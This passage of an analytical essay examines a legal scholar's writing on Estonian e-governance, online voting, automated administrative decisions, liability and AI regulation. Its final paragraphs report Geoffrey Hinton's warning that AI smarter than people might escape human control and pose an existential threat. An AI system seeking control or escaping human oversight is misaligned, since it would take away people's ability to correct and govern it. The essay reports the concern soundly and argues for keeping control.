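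Joining X-Road does not by itself let the town see any data. Before anyone applies, the town and the keeper of the register agree on which kinds of data particular people may see, so an official who handles benefits might have access to addresses but not to other entries. The official then logs in with a personal ID card and code. Because permission belongs to the individual and not to the office, no "authority computer" shows personal data to whoever sits down at it.

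The query goes straight to the source database, which returns the current address, so the town does not need its own address register. The applicant can log in to the state portal, eesti.ee, to see which authority looked at the data and when, and has the right to ask why. The portal does not name the official who made the query, but the authority can identify that person from its own records. The data protection inspectorate also checks for unusual queries.

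Nyman-Metcalf concludes that electronic data can be safer than paper. She is surely right about traceability, as a paper file does not record who has read it. But she goes too far in the 2019 article when she writes that, because officials may have to explain themselves, there is "no risk of careless access" or of their looking out of curiosity. Traceability deters such officials and helps to catch them, but it does not stop them. If the benefits official looks up a former friend's address, the official's permission covers the query, and the abuse comes to light only if the friend checks the portal or an inspector notices, when the official already knows the address. She herself acknowledges the larger danger that a breach could have widespread consequences when so many databases are connected.

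### Trust, voting and people offline

She regards trust as a practical necessity, because a state whose new services attract few users must also keep paying for the old system. She therefore opposes lecturing people about their fears, even unfounded ones. She cites online voting, which Estonia has offered in all its elections since 2005. Voters worried that their votes might not be counted, and although nobody had reported such a failure, the authorities added a way to check.

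Nyman-Metcalf compares Estonia's online voting system to two envelopes. The outer one carries the voter's identity and the inner one the vote, and the system separates them before it opens the inner one. A voter who is pressured at home can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. In 2005 the president challenged the law, arguing partly that it violated the principle of one person, one vote, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

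She had less patience with political opponents of online voting. In 2014 she attributed the Centre Party's campaign against it to electoral calculation, since the party's supporters tended to be older and voted online less. Her explanation may well be right, but it does not answer the technical criticism. In the 2018 essay *Pathfinder*, Drechsler, a professor of governance at TalTech, found about as much scholarship against online voting as for it.

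People who cannot or will not go online are a harder problem for her. In the 2014 chapter she noted that over 94% of Estonian tax declarations were filed electronically in 2012, partly because electronic filers got their refunds months earlier than paper filers. She thought a state might in time abolish the paper route if it gave targeted help to the people still using it. But Ülle Madise, once head of public law at the same law school and by 2018 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, told Drechsler that it must remain possible to live non-digitally in Estonia. Nyman-Metcalf's article quotes former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves's remark that Estonia does not *have* a digital society but *is* one, while Madise denied that Estonia is a digital society.

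Nyman-Metcalf accepts that a state which moves its services online takes on a duty to ensure that people have fast, secure and affordable internet access, much as telecommunications law has long required a basic telephone service for everyone. She has also asked, without settling the question, whether internet providers should give public services priority over other traffic.

### A poor country with little to lose

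Visitors to Estonia almost always ask her how a country just out of occupation, with its economy and administration in very poor shape, managed this in the 1990s. She says there is no agreed answer, then gives the one the system's architects prefer, that Estonia did it because it had no resources. It could not have built a Scandinavian-style administration in a reasonable time, so it had to do something different or stay behind for decades. Politicians and officials took risks, the population was well educated, and early success encouraged more experiments. She expects other poor or newly democratic countries, including some in Africa, to skip stages in the same way.

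Political scientist Meelis Kitsing gives a less heroic account, calling Estonia's digital development "success without strategy". According to his research, as summarised in *The story of e-Estonia* (2017), an article in the journal *Baltic Worlds*, there was no clear grand strategy even in the early 2000s. Estonia spent modestly on information technology from 1995 to 2003, and it passed its e-government laws at about the same time as Latvia and Slovakia. The ID card of 2002 came about fairly accidentally, when the government's interests coincided with those of the banks, which had offered internet banking since 1996.

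Some of this fits her account. A poor country would be expected to spend modestly, and she too credits the banks, whose logins gave people their first access to most e-services. But Latvia had also just emerged from Soviet occupation with little to lose, and its laws came at about the same time, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Estonia was also not starting from nothing, as Drechsler points to Soviet investment in science and engineering there from the 1960s, which left many people who could already work with computers.

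Kitsing's findings also count against her claim that Estonia designed its legal system "from the start" to treat e-governance as part of ordinary governance. The 1997 databases act was the kind of special law she advises against. Estonia apparently adopted her principle after trying another approach, though the principle may still be right.

The historian Aro Velmet, cited in the same *Baltic Worlds* article, objects on political grounds, comparing the Estonian e-state to a "huge app-store" in which citizens use what engineers and officials have made but have no place to discuss which problems need solving. Nyman-Metcalf's writing is open to this criticism. She calls the services citizen-centric, but in most of her examples the citizen receives a service or checks a record. Citizens also have the right to ask an authority why it looked at their data, which gives them some power, but only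 over their own files.

### Rankings and copying

Drechsler checked Estonia's reputation as the world's leading digital government against the standard overall rankings. On 3 September 2018, Estonia was first in none of them, though it was often in the top five. He also describes a closed seminar in Tallinn where a government expert said that 90% of the country's digital publicity was hype and 10% was true, while one or two others said up to half was true. In the same 2014 volume as Nyman-Metcalf's chapter, Madise and Priit Vinkel had reported that Estonia ranked 22nd in a global information technology index for 2013, the highest in Central and Eastern Europe.

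Nyman-Metcalf conceded in 2019 that Estonia "does not even top the various rankings". She blamed this partly on outdated criteria that put the most innovative states at a disadvantage, which is possible but hard to test. She also allowed that other countries might have solutions at least as useful. Drechsler accepts calling Estonia *a* leader but not *the* leader, and in her article Nyman-Metcalf mostly kept to the weaker claim. In her 2016 slides, which were closer to the publicity, she claimed that digital signatures save 2% of GDP but gave no calculation to support it.

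Drechsler and Nyman-Metcalf differ more on whether other countries can use Estonia's model. Drechsler thinks it is of only limited use to them because it depends on Estonia's history, its unusual attitude to the state and its fear of Russia, which makes being well known abroad a matter of security. Nyman-Metcalf has an interest in disagreeing, since she works for an organisation that teaches the model, but she does not tell other countries to copy all of it. She writes that a country needs some form of electronic identification, but that it does not have to be Estonia's. She also thinks the division of responsibility between authorities, which is often the main thing to settle, has to suit the country.

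Other countries can still adopt a fair amount, such as the personal login, the logging of each query and the habit of amending old laws before writing new ones. The once-only principle is harder to adopt because it needs reliable registers and a way to recognise the same person in all of them. Estonia identifies people with a compulsory card and a lifelong number. In the 2014 chapter, Nyman-Metcalf named Britain as a country with ideological opposition to proper identification systems. A government there would have to overcome that opposition or find another way to match the records.

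## Her writing on AI and automated decisions, 2019 to 2026

In March 2018 the Estonian Government Office and the economics ministry set up an expert group to prepare the country for artificial intelligence. The group was to develop a test environment and work out which laws had to change, according to *Estonia*, Nyman-Metcalf's (2026) country report for the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. Estonians were already arguing about a "kratt law", and "kratt" is now everyday Estonian for AI. In folklore a kratt is a servant that its master builds from hay or old household goods and brings to life by giving the devil three drops of blood. It does useful work but has to be watched. Officials have made a pun of the word, *bürokratt*, to name a network of chatbots on public authorities' websites.

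In 2018, opinion in Estonia was leaning towards one general law on liability for algorithms, according to *AI and the Kratt momentum*, a page by the state's investment agency, Invest in Estonia. The idea that prompted the most discussion was to give algorithms their own legal status, as companies have. A bill was to reach parliament by June 2019.

The government commissioned a study from a TalTech team, which advised in 2019 against a single general law on AI because it thought the issues too disparate and much of the technology too undeveloped for meaningful regulation. The expert group also recommended against legal personality for AI. The government dropped the idea of a general law in 2021, when the European Commission announced plans for an AI regulation, and worked on the EU rules instead.

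The study's lead author was Tanel Kerikmäe. Nyman-Metcalf cites it in two texts of 2026 as the work of "Kerikmäe et al.", and it is unclear whether she was a co-author. Its advice fits her general preference for amending ordinary laws over writing special ones. She was also working with Kerikmäe on the subject at the time. On 7 May 2019 the public broadcaster ERR published an article by Nyman-Metcalf and Kerikmäe (2019), *Krattide õiguskuulekusest*, or "On the law-abidingness of kratts". Their longer article, *Machines are taking over* (2021), followed in the *Singapore Academy of Law Journal*. TalTech summarises it as a discussion of liability and legal procedure, with cases from Estonia, and of whether using AI is always appropriate. She later wrote Kerikmäe's obituary, *In memoriam* (2025).

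On 12 May 2022, she led *Should We Automate Just Because We Can?* (2022), a session at the e-Governance Conference that returned to the question of when AI is appropriate. The organisers asked whether technology, law, policy or ethics should set the pace of automation, and whether governments should at some point stop automating even if more is technically possible. They said to expect good questions rather than clear answers. In a podcast introducing the session, *AI to empower data-driven decision making in the public sector* (2022), she also discussed the role of public officials when machines put the facts together.

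### When software may decide

An automated administrative decision is one that a public authority's software issues without an official deciding the case. Nyman-Metcalf probably wrote her country report in the first half of 2025, since she expected some work to be ready by the third quarter of that year. At the time, Estonia had no legal definition of such decisions and no general rule permitting or restricting them. Each authority got its power to automate from the act governing its field, and these acts usually mentioned automatic processing without naming a technology.

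The Tax and Customs Board, for example, automatically adds companies to the VAT register and repays excess tax. Courts may issue payment orders automatically, without a signature, if software can check the conditions. In 2019 the Unemployment Insurance Fund received explicit authority to make automated decisions. It began automating grants that October but didn't automate refusals until February 2023. This was a sensible order, because leaving a person with no income through a mistaken refusal is worse than the state losing some money on a mistaken grant.

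Nyman-Metcalf counts about 170 AI projects in around 60 public authorities, but many automated decisions come from simpler programs that are not AI. Ivo Pilving, who chaired the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, and Monika Mikiver, who advised the Ministry of Justice, explain the difference in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020). In an expert system, such as the program that calculates Estonian land tax, people write all the rules. A learning algorithm adjusts its own parameters until its answers come close to those in a set of past cases.

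The difference matters most where an authority has discretion, the power to choose between several lawful outcomes. Land tax involves no such choice. In *AI in society* (2026), an essay for the e-Governance Academy, Nyman-Metcalf does not object to routine automation. Databases were already updating one another over X-Road before AI, and she expects few protests if they do more of it. But she calls delegating discretion to AI "another thing". She concedes that AI might make fewer mistakes than officials and be less biased, but thinks we largely cannot know whether this is so. Her tentative answer to the 2022 question is that in certain cases we may have to decide against using an available technology.

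"Largely unknowable" is a little too strong. An authority can have officials decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answers and compare the results. That would show whether the software treats one group more harshly than officials do. It would be less useful for finding individual mistakes, since several answers are lawful and a disagreement does not show which answer was wrong.

Estonian courts first considered automated decisions in disputes about forests. The claimants in one case argued that the constitution gave no clear basis for using AI and that AI could not exercise discretion. The authority replied that it had used only semi-automatic processing, not AI, and that officials had set the criteria and checked the results. On 16 December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court accepted that the procedure could protect the claimants' rights, because an unclear case could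 move from the simplified procedure to the full one, which includes a human.

This safeguard works only if something in the system detects that a case is unclear, which did not happen in a later case. The Environmental Board used an expert system to issue tens of thousands of logging permits a year, some within seconds, according to Pilving's *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*. Some permits were for land in the "green network", natural areas that planners want to keep connected. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting the area, so the board had broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the system to take the area into account. A local association, Päraküla selts, challenged the permits for two properties in Pärnu County, as ERR News reported in *Estonia's top court*. The Supreme Court declared them unlawful on 28 September 2023, the date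 given in the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*.

The court did not forbid automated discretion. According to Pilving, software may make standard discretionary decisions, but an official must decide complex or atypical cases. This looks more permissive than Nyman-Metcalf's position, but the two are compatible. Officials who write an expert system's rules exercise their discretion in advance, though in Päraküla they had done it badly. She objects to delegating decisions to a learning algorithm, where nobody has exercised discretion in advance.

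### A benefit refused without reasons

Nyman-Metcalf admits that a lack of reasons for administrative decisions seems insignificant compared with the end of the world. She still thinks giving reasons is one of the small matters that keep an administration human-centred. People who know why an authority decided against them have a better chance of challenging the decision before an independent court. Reasons also help outsiders spot discrimination, corruption and nepotism.

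Suppose a benefit requires 12 months of contributions in the past three years. A woman loses her job and applies, but the software rejects her application because the register shows only 11 months. Her employer had reported one month under a colleague's personal code. If the refusal states the rule and lists the 11 months, she can see that March is missing. She sends in her payslip, an official corrects the register, and she gets the benefit.

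If the refusal says only that she does not qualify and may appeal within 30 days, she can appeal but does not know what to argue. She may guess that the problem is how she left the job and base her appeal on that. She may also assume that the computer counted correctly and give up, and then nobody corrects the register. Nyman-Metcalf values Estonia's ban on duplicate databases because it improves accuracy, but here it works against the applicant because there is no second record to expose the mistake. Any other authority that relies on the applicant's contributions will repeat it.

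A learning algorithm makes the problem worse. Suppose the fund instead used one to predict whether an applicant will really look for work. In the simplest kind, which Pilving and Mikiver describe, the prediction is a weighted sum,

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact about the applicant, such as her age or her previous spells of unemployment, and each w is a weight that the program has learned from earlier applicants. The fund could print all the weights and she would still have no legal reason for the refusal. The weights reflect how people with similar records behaved, whereas the law asks what she is doing. Larger models combine so many such equations that even their makers may be unable to follow a single result.

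Estonian law already requires authorities to give reasons, and the Unemployment Insurance Fund's automated decisions explain how to contest them. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, finds that other legal systems are generally moving towards more human oversight and a wider duty to give reasons as automation grows, though they differ a good deal on access to source code and training data.

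### Who is responsible

Nyman-Metcalf concludes from the court cases that the administration is responsible for its decisions whatever technology it uses. Estonian judgments so far support this conclusion. In July 2023, in a case about placing pupils in schools, the Tallinn Administrative Court pointed out that somebody orders the software and sets its parameters. If the instructions are wrong or unlawful, the result will also be wrong, and the authority has to correct it.

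In many complaints about AI, she adds, it turned out that a human had made the final discretionary decision. Some complaints also depend on what counts as AI. In another judgment, of 6 December 2022, the Tallinn court took its explanation of AI from a 2009 dictionary of Estonian, which describes a machine with human-like abilities such as thinking, planning and creativity. Hardly any permit system would fit that description. An authority can therefore often defeat an objection to AI by showing that it used something simpler, as the forest authority tried to do. The distinction should matter less since Päraküla, because the Supreme Court treats an algorithm's decision as an administrative act like any other.

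She calls the principle of responsibility reasonable but doubts that it is future-proof. Authorities may know less and less about how their systems reach decisions, until they either feel unable to take responsibility or are responsible for something they cannot affect. She suggests that discretionary decisions should then stay with humans, but asks whether anyone can keep AI from such powers indefinitely.

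Employers commonly pay for damage that their employees cause, even damage they did not know about and could not have prevented. A state could likewise compensate the sawmill worker without understanding the program behind the refusal. But she wants a correct decision. A court that finds a refusal unlawful normally annuls it and sends the case back, which helps her little if the authority can only run the same program on the same data. States will therefore probably still have to pay for wrong decisions after their authorities have lost the ability to correct them. To keep that ability, an authority needs officials who can still decide such cases themselves, and their salaries use up part of the money that automation was supposed to save.

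### Whether general law is enough

In her country report, Nyman-Metcalf extends her general view of e-governance to automated decisions, which she thinks the Administrative Procedure Act and the rules on data protection and access to information already cover. Päraküla supports this, since the court needed no special AI law to strike down the permits. Another case that Pilving describes also supports it. A Mr Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through the police portal, which would not accept the application without a psychiatrist's certificate, and waiting times were too long for him to get one by the deadline. The Supreme Court excused his lateness because the Administrative Procedure Act obliges authorities to accept incomplete applications and allow time to complete them.

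The same case also exposes a weakness in her position, because general law mostly works after the decision, for people who go to court. Mr Tammer won, but the next applicant could presumably run into the same refusal, since the majority did not consider the portal's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help to correct them. The system issues permits in seconds, but the judgment came more than two years after the Environmental Board registered the Päraküla permits in May 2021.

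The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, has since passed its own rules by 46 votes to 7, after an earlier bill lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. It describes the new bill as a technology-neutral framework for automated procedures in the Administrative Procedure Act. The bill defines an automated procedure as one without direct human intervention. It also requires clear notification, so that people know why an authority has made a decision and how they can challenge it. The vote apparently took place on 17 June 2026, the date that Omniva's *Postal Act Adopted by the Estonian Parliament Modernizes Postal Services* (2026) gives for another act from the same sitting.

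The amendment makes Nyman-Metcalf's report out of date on one point, since Estonia now has a general rule. It otherwise somewhat supports her view, because Parliament put the rules in an ordinary act, where she thought they belonged. She had also noted that the government was planning them. But existing law was not enough on its own, and some people doubt that the new rules are adequate. In *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõule*, an opinion on the bill, a group of university staff complained that the bill's explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to the effects on fundamental rights.

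Technological neutrality also has a drawback. Pilving and Mikiver accept that a malfunctioning expert system can break the law, but they consider legislation for AI, and especially for self-learning algorithms, "the real challenge". Such algorithms find statistical correlations, not causal or legal relationships, and could not produce explanations of their decisions when Pilving and Mikiver were writing. The two lawyers warn that rushing to use them would be like governing by horoscope. Their argument is stronger here. A neutral rule covers both the land-tax calculator and the learning algorithm, although an official can check the calculator's result by hand. Rules about training data or testing would be necessary for the algorithm but pointless for the calculator.

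The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, supplies some of these. It classes AI that public authorities use to decide on benefits as high-risk. Such systems must be documented and overseen by humans, and people affected by their decisions have a right to an explanation. The act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the sawmill worker's first refusal would still fall under national law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the act, partly to delay the high-risk duties.

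Nyman-Metcalf sees the early revision as a sign of how hard AI is to regulate, but she does not conclude that the EU should have waited. Her position has shifted somewhat since the 2019 study. She now writes that the technology is still disparate and developing fast, but so widespread that regulation is meaningful. She values the AI Act mainly because it creates institutions that can assess risks.

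### Legal personality and loss of control

She gives one sentence of her essay to the 2018 idea of a legal status for algorithms. She finds it difficult to see how legal personality would help unless the AI itself could answer in court and repair the damage. Supporters could reply that a company cannot speak in court either, but it has directors to represent it and assets to pay with, and a law could give an AI representatives and assets too. That might help when a private AI system causes damage and its owner has no money. It would not help the sawmill worker, who can already sue a solvent public authority and would only have another defendant to deal with.

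Estonia is now going in the opposite direction, by tying AI to people. In October 2026 the economics minister wanted to speed up a bill on registering AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. Other bodies had 12 days to comment, and practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026), a report in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. In November the government approved the creation of a code for such agents, according to the same newspaper's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов* (2026). The code is meant to show whether a person or an agent has acted, and to link everything the agent does to a particular person. This rule fits Nyman-Metcalf's view of responsibility well, but it is specific to one technology, and she usually advises against such rules.

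She is no more hopeful about getting rid of AI. She writes that people once wanted to un-invent cars and nuclear weapons too, and that the debates showed how futile this was. If some states gave AI up, other states or private groups would continue in secret, which would be more dangerous. She sees little chance of a global agreement in 2026, and as in her remarks on space mining, she distrusts firms that seek short-term profit. However, states can ban a use of something they cannot abolish, a conclusion she does not draw from the nuclear comparison. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans nuclear weapons from orbit.

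She defers to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, on the largest risk. She quotes his warning that digital beings more intelligent than people would be a long-term existential threat, and that nobody knows whether humans can stay in control. She takes him seriously because he is an expert. Fear of new technology has often come from not understanding it, and explanation could relieve that fear, but not the fears of someone who already understands the technology.

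Nyman-Metcalf accepts Hinton's uncertainty but puts no probability on catastrophe. She quotes his call for urgent research on how to keep such beings from wanting control, but does not pursue it. She is more concerned that extreme debates may draw attention away from immediate harms to the rule of law and to people's daily lives. She gives no evidence that they do, and in her own essay her worry and Hinton's are closely related. An authority that is responsible for decisions it can neither explain nor change has lost control in much the sense that Hinton means, though on a smaller scale. She says "we should at least try" to keep control, by insisting that human rights still apply and by obliging those who develop and use AI to consider what harm it might do.
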